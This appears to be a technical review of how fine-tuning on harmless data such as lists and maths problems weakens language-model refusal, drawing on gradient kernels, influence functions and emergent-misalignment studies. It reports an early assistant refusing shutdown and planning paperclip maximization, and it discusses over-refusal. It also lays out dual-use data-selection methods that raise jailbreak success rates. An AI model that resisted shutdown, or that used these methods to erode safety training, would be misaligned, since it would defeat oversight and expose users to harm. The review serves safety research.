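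Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found a different kind of linearity, in how models change during training. In 13 set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they fitted a straight line over time to each parameter and to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of reasoning texts. These lines typically explained more than 70% of the variation. In supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, lines fitted to the parameters explained around 40%.

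The pattern remained when the researchers raised the learning rate to ten times a typical value, replaced the Adam variant with plain gradient descent, or left out the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They attribute the pattern to noise in the rewards. Every token in an answer receives the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the result. Most of these signals cancel when averaged over many answers, leaving a steady push towards patterns that successful answers share.

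Linearity over time and linearity in the parameters are different properties. A linear model trained with squared loss slows down as it approaches its targets, so its outputs follow a curve over time. Conversely, parameters can move at constant speed through a region where the gradients change. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that links the two properties, but it assumes that training stays close to linear, so it can't count as evidence that training does so.

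Their measurements are still consistent with linearization along the training path, since parameters and log-probabilities both moved in nearly straight lines. But the texts they tracked came from the base model's own reasoning, not from unfamiliar requests. Both groups also rewarded verifiably correct answers, mostly to reasoning problems, so their results are indirect evidence about refusal training.

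### Drift into safety-sensitive directions

A linear approximation could predict most outputs well and still miss a loss of safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. First-order reasoning suggests that refusal should not weaken, because safety seems to depend on a few directions among a model's billions of parameters, and a random update would barely move the model along them. If 1,000 out of a billion dimensions matter for safety, on average one millionth of a random update's squared length lies in them.

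Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the loss of safety is about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to movement in each direction. They then state three conditions, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

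- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all of the sensitivity in F lies in a few directions.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient is nearly perpendicular to those directions at the start.
- **Curvature coupling:** the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards those directions as training proceeds.

Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H the table of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After training for a time t, the parameters have changed by about

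Δ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

If initial orthogonality and curvature coupling both hold, movement in the sensitive directions comes mostly from the second term and grows with t², where t is training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse after a stable period.

The proof doesn't establish fourth-power growth in the loss of safety at the very start of training, because its formula for that loss carries an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. A tighter treatment of the error might establish it. The law also needs enough time for the curved part of the path to outweigh any small initial overlap. If the sensitive directions themselves rotate during training, the coupling must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of that rotation too.

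The main proof also assumes that the starting model is optimal, meaning that it already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers. The gradient of the average safety score is then zero, so fine-tuning can't change that score at first order, whatever the data. Real models fall well short of optimal. In one of the experiments described earlier, GPT-4o mini refused fewer than half of the openly harmful English requests.

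In an appendix, Springer and colleagues replace optimality with a weaker condition, under which an update Δ must reduce safety by at least ½ ΔᵀFΔ minus a cubic error. This still forces the safety gradient to be zero, because otherwise some small update would improve safety by more than the condition allows. In a model that refuses imperfectly, the gradient may not be zero, so the first-order effect can be the largest and can weaken or strengthen refusal.

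The experiments support parts of the theory. To test low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients for 100 safe answers from a public dataset and compressed the gradient of each parameter matrix to 4,096 numbers. As predicted, a few large eigenvalues dominated the resulting Fisher matrices. However, the small sample accounts for some of this concentration, because each Fisher matrix was built from one gradient per answer and so could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

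They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each fine-tuned model, where Δ is the total change in parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was generally higher after training on harmful answers, bad medical advice and risky financial advice than after training on ordinary data such as dialogue summaries.

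One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected for its effect on safety. Full fine-tuning on this set raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70, but the score did not clearly single it out. The score also did not clearly track harmfulness with LoRA. Fine-tuning did not always damage safety, since Llama's rating was 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems.

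None of these experiments tracked the loss of safety over time or measured curvature coupling, which Springer and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to measure. The drift mechanism and the fourth-power law are therefore still untested in language models.

Even if all three conditions hold, they don't refute the kernel formula for a whole training run, because the same drift can occur in a linear model. In an invented example, two training examples have output gradients (1, 1) and (2, −1), where the second coordinate is a safety-sensitive direction. Training has to raise both outputs by 1. With squared loss, the first step moves the parameters along the sum of the gradients, (3, 0), which causes no movement in the sensitive direction. But this step raises the second output twice as fast as the first, so the second example soon has less error left to correct, and the two examples'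 updates no longer cancel in the sensitive direction. By the end of training, the parameters have moved by (2/3, 1/3), which includes a shift of 1/3 in the sensitive direction.

The kernel formula predicts that end point exactly, although extending the first step in a straight line does not. The kernel is 2 for the first example with itself, 5 for the second with itself, and 1 between the two. Weighting the examples by 4/9 and 1/9 satisfies both targets and gives 4/9 × (1, 1) + 1/9 × (2, −1) = (2/3, 1/3).

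The argument by Springer and colleagues therefore counts mainly against safety checks that use only the first, averaged gradient. Curvature can come from changing errors on individual examples, as it does here, or from changes in the output gradients. Only changes in the output gradients violate the assumption of fixed features and limit how long the pretrained kernel stays accurate. The experiments do not separate the two sources of curvature. To predict damage to refusal, a developer would need to compute the kernel between each training example and the safety examples, and recompute it if training changes the gradients substantially.

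## What influence functions show about generalization and model size

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given example. It uses the same gradients as the kernel but reweights them to account for the rest of the training data. Researchers have used influence functions to trace a model's answers to individual pretraining texts and so learn which texts the model treats as related.

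### Gradients reweighted by curvature

Suppose the parameters θ minimize the average loss J over N training examples, and a researcher adds example m with a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, θ + Δ, the gradient of the total loss must again be zero. The gradient of J was zero at θ, so after a small move it is about HΔ, where H is the table of second derivatives of J. This gives HΔ + ε∇L(m) ≈ 0, or Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(m). Any output f therefore changes by about ε times

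influence of m on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(m)

and one extra copy of m corresponds to ε = 1/N.

A single gradient step on m changes f in proportion to −∇f · ∇L(m), so the influence formula adds only H⁻¹, which divides movement in each direction by the curvature of the training loss. For example, a hypothetical model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The gradient of the log-probability is (1, 1) for an answer, (3, 0) for one training text and (0, 1) for another. The plain kernel is 3 for the first text and 1 for the second. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.3 and 2, so the second text has more influence. The first text has less because the other training data strongly constrains the first parameter, so an extra copy of the text hardly moves it.

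Neural networks don't meet this formula's assumptions, because developers rarely train them to a minimum and H may have zero or negative curvature in some directions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore replaced H with G + λI. G approximates H by treating the model's outputs as linear in its parameters, and the small number λ keeps the curvature positive. For a language model, G is a Fisher information matrix, the kind of matrix that Springer and colleagues used to measure loss of safety.

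With this replacement, the formula estimates only how the finished model would adjust to the extra text while staying close to its current parameters and to its current outputs on the training data. Grosse and colleagues warn that this estimate can miss learning that requires several parameter matrices to change together.

### Making the calculation feasible

For one matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, G would have about 280 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which relies on a matrix's gradient on a single token being the outer product of the backward signal d and the activation a. If a and d vary independently, G can be computed from two much smaller matrices, the average outer product of a with itself (A) and the same average for d (S). A and S together have about 34 million entries,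 and inverting G requires only their inverses.

Leaving out λ, this changes the contribution of each pair of tokens to the kernel from (a · a′) × (d · d′) to

(a · A⁻¹a′) × (d · S⁻¹d′)

A is large in the directions that most activations share, so A⁻¹ shrinks those directions and gives more weight to unusual features that the two texts have in common.

EK-FAC keeps the directions it obtains from A and S but re-estimates the curvature along each one, without assuming that the curvature splits into two factors. It treats the layers as independent. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed.

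The main remaining bottleneck is computing the gradient of every candidate text. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. One shortcut was to keep only the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores, a standard search measure of how many distinctive words a text shares with the query. This filter is biased because it misses cases where the model connects texts with few words in common. For most of the study, the researchers instead compressed the gradients of many queries so that they fitted in memory together, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all of them. They scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, which is still only a fraction of the corpus.

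To check the estimates, they directly optimized the adjustment that the formula approximates, in several small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the results about as well as those from LiSSA, an older and much slower method, and both did better than the plain inner product of gradients. In the language model, the texts that the inner product ranked highest had no noticeable relation to the queries.

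This validation covers only the narrower question about small adjustments to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a language model with or without the influential texts, which would have been far too expensive.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each pair of prompt and answer, they searched for training sequences that made the answer more probable. Many of the answers came from an early Anthropic assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four.

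In one query, a user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and proposes that they take turns deferring to each other. The assistant rejects the proposal, partly because it "encourages a race to the bottom". For the smallest model, the most influential sequence was a comment about parody that happened to contain the phrase "race to the bottom". For the largest model, it was an article on how to design an AI agent's objectives so that, for example, a cleaning robot doesn't damage the floor while trying out new methods. Other queries followed the same pattern.

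| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Comic account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister, mentioning the band Nickelback | Post about a Nickelback song | Satire about Brexit |
| Word problem about selling clips | Legal dispute about clips on a lift | Calculation of an average number of friends |
| Search algorithm with uninformative variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

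Simple factual queries were an exception. When the query was a sentence stating that inflation is often measured by the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's influential texts contained that fact.

The displayed texts are a selection. For the word problem and the algorithm, the examples for the largest model ranked second and third. The researchers set aside sequences in which a few tokens carried nearly all the influence, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether these sequences reflect real influence or errors in the method. If the influence is real, the published examples make the models' generalization look more thematic than it is.

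Model size also affected influence across languages. For two queries, one about shutting down the assistant and one about the composition of water, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each model. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English sequences again. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew steadily with size. This is the finding most relevant to safety training in a single language, but it rests on two queries, and neither was a harmful request. It also covers only Korean and Turkish, which have far more online text than a language such as Yoruba.

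The middle layers produced the most abstract connections. When the researchers restricted the inflation query to the upper or lower layers, the top sequence contained the words "Consumer Price Index". When they used only the middle layers, the top sequence was about trade deficits and consumer confidence and didn't name the index. This gives some support to the common practice of reading middle-layer activations to find out what a request is about.

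### Concentrated influence and word order

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

No single text determined an answer. An influence score of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a sequence scoring above 1. The method traced famous quotations to texts containing the same quotation, so it can detect clear memorization, but the researchers found no clear case of it in the assistant's ordinary answers.

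Unexpectedly, influence nearly vanished when a training text mentioned the answer before the material in the prompt. The researchers tested this with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much made-up training sentences influenced it. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. The sentence "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence. Deleting the part about the presidency from this reversed sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

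The same effect appeared in translation. One text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When the order within each pair was reversed, its influence fell to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model processes words it has already read starting in the lower layers, but predicts the next word in detail in the upper layers. Training on the reversed sentence therefore changes how the lower layers represent Zorald Pfaff, whereas answering the query requires the upper layers to predict the name. A model might still learn the reversed relation over a full training run, through changes that influence functions don't capture.

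This limit alone does not predict gaps in safety training, because the harmful request comes before the refusal both in the training data and in use. But training on one text can have very little effect on how a model handles another text with the same meaning, so similarity of meaning is not enough to predict how the effects of training spread.

### Role-playing and the limits of the design

In three queries, the early assistant spoke like a dangerous AI from fiction. It refused to consent to being shut down, planned to make paperclips until resources ran out, and said its goal was to become superintelligent. For the shutdown query, the largest model's most influential text was a scene about Hal, a spaceship's computer, from a science fiction novel. The next was a story about a man near death in a desert. For the other two queries, the top texts were almost all articles about catastrophic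 risks from AI. For the smallest model, the top texts mostly just shared words with the query.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating, at an abstract level, behaviour described in its training data, rather than planning how to survive. They call the evidence against planning weak, because if a model had learned to plan from very many texts, the influence of each one could be too small to stand out.

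The study shows which pretraining texts made certain answers more available to a model before fine-tuning, but it can't show why the fine-tuned assistant gave one answer instead of another. Fine-tuning is also harder to analyse with influence functions because many parameter settings fit the small training set equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the optimizer.

The scale finding may also apply to safety training. The study's gradients come from pretrained models, and the first steps of fine-tuning use the same kind of gradient. If English and Korean texts influence each other more in a larger model, training on an English refusal might also have more effect on how that model responds to a Korean request.

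The reweighting weakens this argument. The effect of a plain gradient step depends on the unweighted inner product of gradients, and in the 810-million-parameter model, ranking texts by that inner product picked out ones unrelated to the query. Adam rescales the gradient, but not by the inverse curvature used in EK-FAC. The thematic connections may therefore affect fine-tuning less than they affect the influence scores. Even if they do affect fine-tuning, a harmless text can share a theme with a harmful one, so the connections could also lead to over-refusal.

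### Has the scale finding been replicated?

Later studies partly support the scale finding, but none repeats the original comparison across four model sizes with the same kinds of query.

The closest study is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. A document that influenced the answer to one maths question often had a similar influence on other questions that required the same procedure with different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions. It was also mostly absent for superficially similar questions that needed no reasoning, so shared wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

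They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, although the larger model's questions were more obscure. For the maths questions, they found 7.4% of the answers with the smaller model and none with the larger. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

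This agrees with the earlier finding that large models draw on texts related by more than shared words. The correlation between slope questions was also strongest in the larger model. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Ruis and colleagues did not measure whether word overlap mattered less in the larger model. They did find the same power law among the top scores.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that as parameters and training data increased, the texts that most influenced a model's answer to a factual question more often included ones that state the fact. But even in the largest model, training on texts that state the fact changed the answer's probability much less than training on the texts with the highest influence scores.

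Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a hint of the same pattern in much smaller models, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They traced the models' correct use of reflexive pronouns such as "himself" back to the training sentences that influenced it. As training data increased, fewer of these sentences contained that exact construction and more were only related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Results for the other three grammatical constructions changed little. They trained each model with only one random seed.

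Other evidence suggests that size matters less. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on the same range of data mixtures. Changing the mixture usually affected test loss similarly at both sizes. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, because two models can respond alike to a whole mixture while depending on different texts within it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), OLMo2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters shared only 41.5% of their most influential examples.

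### Doubts about the method

The examples in the original study look convincing partly because readers can see a connection between the query and the text. Sindlinger and colleagues tested such judgements by retraining. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained a second model on the remaining data. They selected the queries that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, and checked whether influence scores for those queries identified the removed sentences.

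The share of the ten most influential sentences that came from the removed set varied widely. It reached 86% for one pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, where a simple word search found only removed sentences. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Many of these sentences could still help the model, so they are not necessarily errors, but a high influence score doesn't show that a text contains the property a researcher has in mind.

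Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with ordinary examples. The models went from answering less than 1% of harmful test requests to answering about 90%, while ordinary examples alone had almost no effect on Llama 2. The harmful examples were clearly responsible, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

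With 230 ordinary examples in the mixture, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first for at most 7.3% of test requests in Llama 2 and 21.2% in Mistral. Simple similarity between activations did so for 97.7% and 96.0%. But harmful examples made up only 51% of its top 20 in Llama 2 and 16% in Mistral, so it was much better at finding one harmful example than at finding all of them. The task may also favour this method, because similar wording can make activations similar. In the example that Li and colleagues show, the test request and the matching training request both ask for "step-by-step instructions".

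Li and colleagues attribute the failures of influence functions to errors in approximating the curvature, to fine-tuning that stops before reaching a minimum, and, more fundamentally, to the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. They did not test EK-FAC. In a separate retraining check, Ruis and colleagues removed the examples with the highest EK-FAC scores from a fine-tuning set. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random or by gradient similarity.

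Better approximations may account for part of the disagreement. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three influence methods and found that the plain gradient comparison was consistently the weakest. K-FAC was the most reliable overall, and adding the eigenvalue correction to it brought no clear improvement. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC, the corrected version, to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. In its accuracy test, on a model with a single stage of training, EK-FAC scored 0.612 with all the parameters it covers and 0.523 with the MLPs alone. Grosse and colleagues used only the MLPs, so their rankings probably missed some influence.

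### Influence on harmful behaviour after fine-tuning

Influence scores have also had some success in experiments on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of mostly unrelated test questions. Removing a random fifth of the data before training barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

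The ranking was informative across its whole range. Training on the most influential tenth of the data produced a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. These comparisons used 12 training runs per condition, so they are stronger evidence than rankings that nobody has tested by retraining. Unlike in the pretraining studies, EK-FAC was only slightly better than plain gradient similarity here. Scores from one model worked less well for choosing data for another.

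Influence scores measure different things depending on the output chosen. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that the usual choice, the loss on a test answer, tends to select training examples that share general features with the query rather than the harmful trait. Paulo and colleagues reduced this problem by contrasting misaligned answers with acceptable answers to the same question, which cancels features common to both, such as giving advice in English.

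Paulo and colleagues computed their gradients after fine-tuning on bad advice, when the model was already misaligned. Their results show that gradient similarity can identify the examples behind a broad change in behaviour, but not that the similarity existed before fine-tuning. Testing that would require similarity scores from the original model.

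## Whether gradient similarity tracks the features that matter for safety

Gradient similarity can help identify which training examples caused a change in behaviour, but the influence studies do not establish whether it reflects harmfulness or surface traits such as format, length and opening words. If it reflects surface traits, training on harmless data could weaken refusal.

### Harmless data that weakens refusal

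In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and tested them on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first had a similar effect on both models. Ordinary instruction data, including the public datasets Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened refusal, though less.

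Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may forget their safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. Neither suggestion identifies which harmless examples make a model less safe. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched for them in Alpaca and Dolly. They used keywords to remove harmful entries and refusals, then ranked the remaining examples by their similarity to ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

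He and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. Representation matching compares the final-layer activations at the last token of each answer. Gradient matching compares the gradients of the loss on the first ten tokens of each answer. They adapted gradient matching from LESS, a 2024 technique for selecting fine-tuning data, and simplified it by using gradients only from the start of training. Raw inner products were biased towards short answers, so they normalized the gradients. They also subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same ten harmful requests.

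They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests. They defined the attack success rate as the share of answers that GPT-3.5 gave the highest harmfulness rating. It was 0% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
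| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples produced a rate of 65.8%. The Alpaca selections also damaged other models. In Llama 3 8B, the rate was 25.9% with random examples, 57.0% with examples chosen by representation, and 43.3% with examples chosen by gradient.

He and colleagues computed all these similarities in a model that had already gone through safety training, so their results show which features matter at that stage, but not whether the similarities date from pretraining.

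### Lists, maths and opening words

The most damaging examples had little to do with harmful topics. The top Alpaca examples chosen by representation similarity were all answered with lists, and 45 of the 100 chosen by gradient similarity asked for a list. When He and colleagues used hate speech instead of illegal activities as the harmful reference, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

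To check whether these formats were responsible, they trained the model on random examples of each format. The attack success rate was 39.4% after training on 100 list examples and 56.3% after 100 maths examples, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds. They also rewrote the answers in a random set as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The requests stayed the same, so the change in format must have caused most of the increase.

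He et al. suggest that the first few words of an answer are important. A model trained on lists may begin its answer to a harmful request with "1." instead of "I'm sorry", and then go on to give the harmful instructions. If so, gradient similarity does track a feature that affects refusal, namely how an answer begins, but harmless and harmful answers can share that feature.

The average cosine similarities to the harmful gradients were small, at 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K (a dataset of school maths problems) and −0.04 for random examples. Random GSM8K problems produced an attack success rate of 41.0%, about the same as random lists, although GSM8K's similarity was much lower. The sign of the similarity was therefore more informative here than its size.

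### Gradients compared with representations

He and colleagues found gradient matching more consistent across datasets than representation matching. Fine-tuning on the 100 GSM8K problems that gradient matching ranked highest produced an attack success rate of 53.4%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 ranked lowest. Accuracy on new maths problems was similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%, so a developer could avoid much of the damage with little loss of accuracy. Representation matching ranked the problems in the wrong order, with attack success rates of 18.3% for the highest-ranked and 47.3% for the lowest-ranked. Activations omit the backward signal, so representation matching can fail in this way even when two activations are close.

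However, the comparison was uneven, because only gradient matching used refusals as a second reference. Without the refusals, the top gradient selections produced rates of 46.6% on Alpaca and 4.9% on Dolly, both lower than with representation matching. The lowest-ranked examples, which should have been the safest, produced rates of 53.1% and 47.9%. Adding the refusals reduced those rates to 3.8% and 17.5%.

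An invented example shows why subtracting similarity to refusals helps. Suppose a gradient has two entries, one for complying instead of refusing and one for writing fluent prose. A harmful answer has the gradient (1, 1), a refusal (−1, 1), a harmless list (0.5, −0.5) and a harmless story (0, 0.8). Measured by dot product, the list's similarity to the harmful answer is 0 and the story's is 0.8, so the story looks more dangerous. After subtracting similarity to the refusal, the list scores 1 and the story scores 0.

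Much of the similarity between two gradients can thus come from features that harmful answers share with refusals. Paulo and colleagues used the same kind of contrast. This may partly explain why gradient similarity worked well in their experiments but poorly in those by Li and colleagues, although the tasks also differed.

### Choosing data with little gradient conflict

Harmless data conflicts with refusal training when a training step that improves the harmless answers also makes refusals less likely. If this conflict were the whole cause of the damage, a developer could prevent the damage by choosing examples with little conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and on two versions given extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000.

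They fine-tuned all the parameters of each version on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for low conflict. One ranking used similarity to the gradient of harmful examples, and the other used a 2025 method for finding outliers. Before this fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2% for the standard version and 0% for the other two.

| Version | Random examples | Least conflict, harmful-gradient ranking | Least conflict, outlier ranking |
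|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra training on 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra training on 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples by gradient lowered the attack success rate by up to 29 percentage points, so gradient direction affects how much damage fine-tuning does. But every low-conflict set produced a rate above 52%, and one did worse than random examples. Conflict as measured by the two rankings therefore accounted for only part of the damage in these experiments.

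The training method had a larger effect than the choice of data. With LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples led to rates of only 2.4%, 24.5% and 11.0% in the three versions, though 5,000 examples raised them to between 31% and 59%. Full fine-tuning also damaged other abilities. In the version with 256 extra examples, it reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.5% to 52.5%, while accuracy with LoRA was 67.5%. Some of the lost refusals may therefore reflect general damage from large updates.

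One weakness of the gradient conflict test is that Guo and colleagues' first ranking, as they describe it, used only the harmful gradient, which He and colleagues had found unreliable. In He and colleagues' study, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples under that method produced a rate of 53.1%, close to Guo and colleagues' results, whereas a ranking that also used refusals produced 3.8%. The two studies used different models and test requests, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Guo and colleagues have not shown that examples chosen with the ranking that includes refusals would do as much damage.

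Even a good ranking based on initial gradients has limits, because gradients change during training. Training on 100 examples for five epochs in batches of 20 takes 25 steps, and curvature can turn later updates towards directions that affect refusal.

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mainly disrupts a late stage of processing, where the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal. Copying the final-layer activation from the safe model into the damaged one recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This is weak evidence about where the damage arises, because the final activation almost completely determines the next token, whatever happened in earlier layers. A simpler intervention, making the damaged model begin with "I'm sorry", supports the importance of opening words. It lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in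 the version with 256 extra examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

### Over-refusal as the opposite error

Fine-tuning on harmless lists can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which Lu and colleagues traced to a large gradient kernel between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

They also tracked the probability of standard refusal phrases while training Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a question about how hurricanes form, it reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, so refusal had spread slightly even to a request with no alarming words. A test that records only the model's most likely answer would miss this change.

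Lu and colleagues report the overall size of the table of kernel entries, which has no sign. A large value means that training on one request can strongly affect another, but it doesn't show whether refusal becomes more or less likely. The evidence for the direction of the effect comes from the refusal rates, which rose for both kinds of request during training.

The look-alikes were similar to ordinary requests as well as harmful ones. Their kernel with ordinary requests was larger than the kernel among ordinary requests. Training that answers one group and refuses the other could therefore influence them in both directions.

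### What the leading eigenvectors represent

Examining the kernel's eigenvectors is a more general way to find out which features matter. An eigenvector assigns a number to each input in a set, such that multiplying the list of numbers by the kernel table only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. In a linear model trained with squared loss, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is the training time.

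In the earlier example, where a harmful request and a look-alike have a kernel of 0.9, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the ratio between them is the 19-fold difference in learning speed. So if the leading eigenvectors correspond to surface traits, training will use those traits first.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether the kernel's leading eigenvectors match interpretable features. One experiment used a small network trained to add two numbers modulo 29. Researchers already knew that such a network solves the task with sine and cosine waves. The 56 leading eigenvectors almost exactly matched waves based on the separate inputs, and the next 56 closely matched waves based on their sum and difference.

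The first group matched even before training because of how Lin had encoded the inputs. The match for the sum waves developed as the network learned a general solution. Leading eigenvectors can therefore reflect either the format of the data or something a model has learned.

Lin also examined Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, on 1,024 passages from simple stories. For each of 14 grammatical features of the predicted next word, Lin selected the best match from the top 25 eigenvectors at each layer, then tested it on passages not used in the selection. On 13 of the 14 features, the eigenvectors scored higher than the main directions of variation in the activations. For nouns, the eigenvectors scored 0.994 and the activation directions 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

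These results show that some leading eigenvectors are meaningful, but Lin used gradients of the model's output, which is closely tied to the grammar of the next word. Harmfulness may be much harder to detect this way. Lin tested no safety features and did not intervene on the eigenvectors to see whether behaviour changed.

Evidence from image models suggests that leading eigenvectors can align with the wrong feature. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of training images of waterbirds have a watery background, so a network can often identify the bird from the background alone. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) measured how well different labels aligned with the leading eigenvectors of a pretrained image network during further training. Labels that reflected such shortcuts aligned better than the correct labels, both on Waterbirds and on a dataset of faces.

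Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the comparison is not fully independent of what the network had learned. It also does not show that language models have the same problem. But refusal data could contain a similar shortcut if the harmful requests paired with refusals consistently differ in vocabulary or format from the harmless requests paired with answers.

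### What contrastive examples can repair

Contrastive examples break such a shortcut by varying harm while keeping a surface trait fixed. In the worked kernel example, adding harmless English chat removed the contribution of English and the chat format to refusal. The effect can be weaker with real training data. Lu and colleagues added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with proper answers, to the refusal training. On a benchmark of new look-alikes, the share that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered fell from 72% to 69%, and for Llama 3 8B it stayed at 59%.

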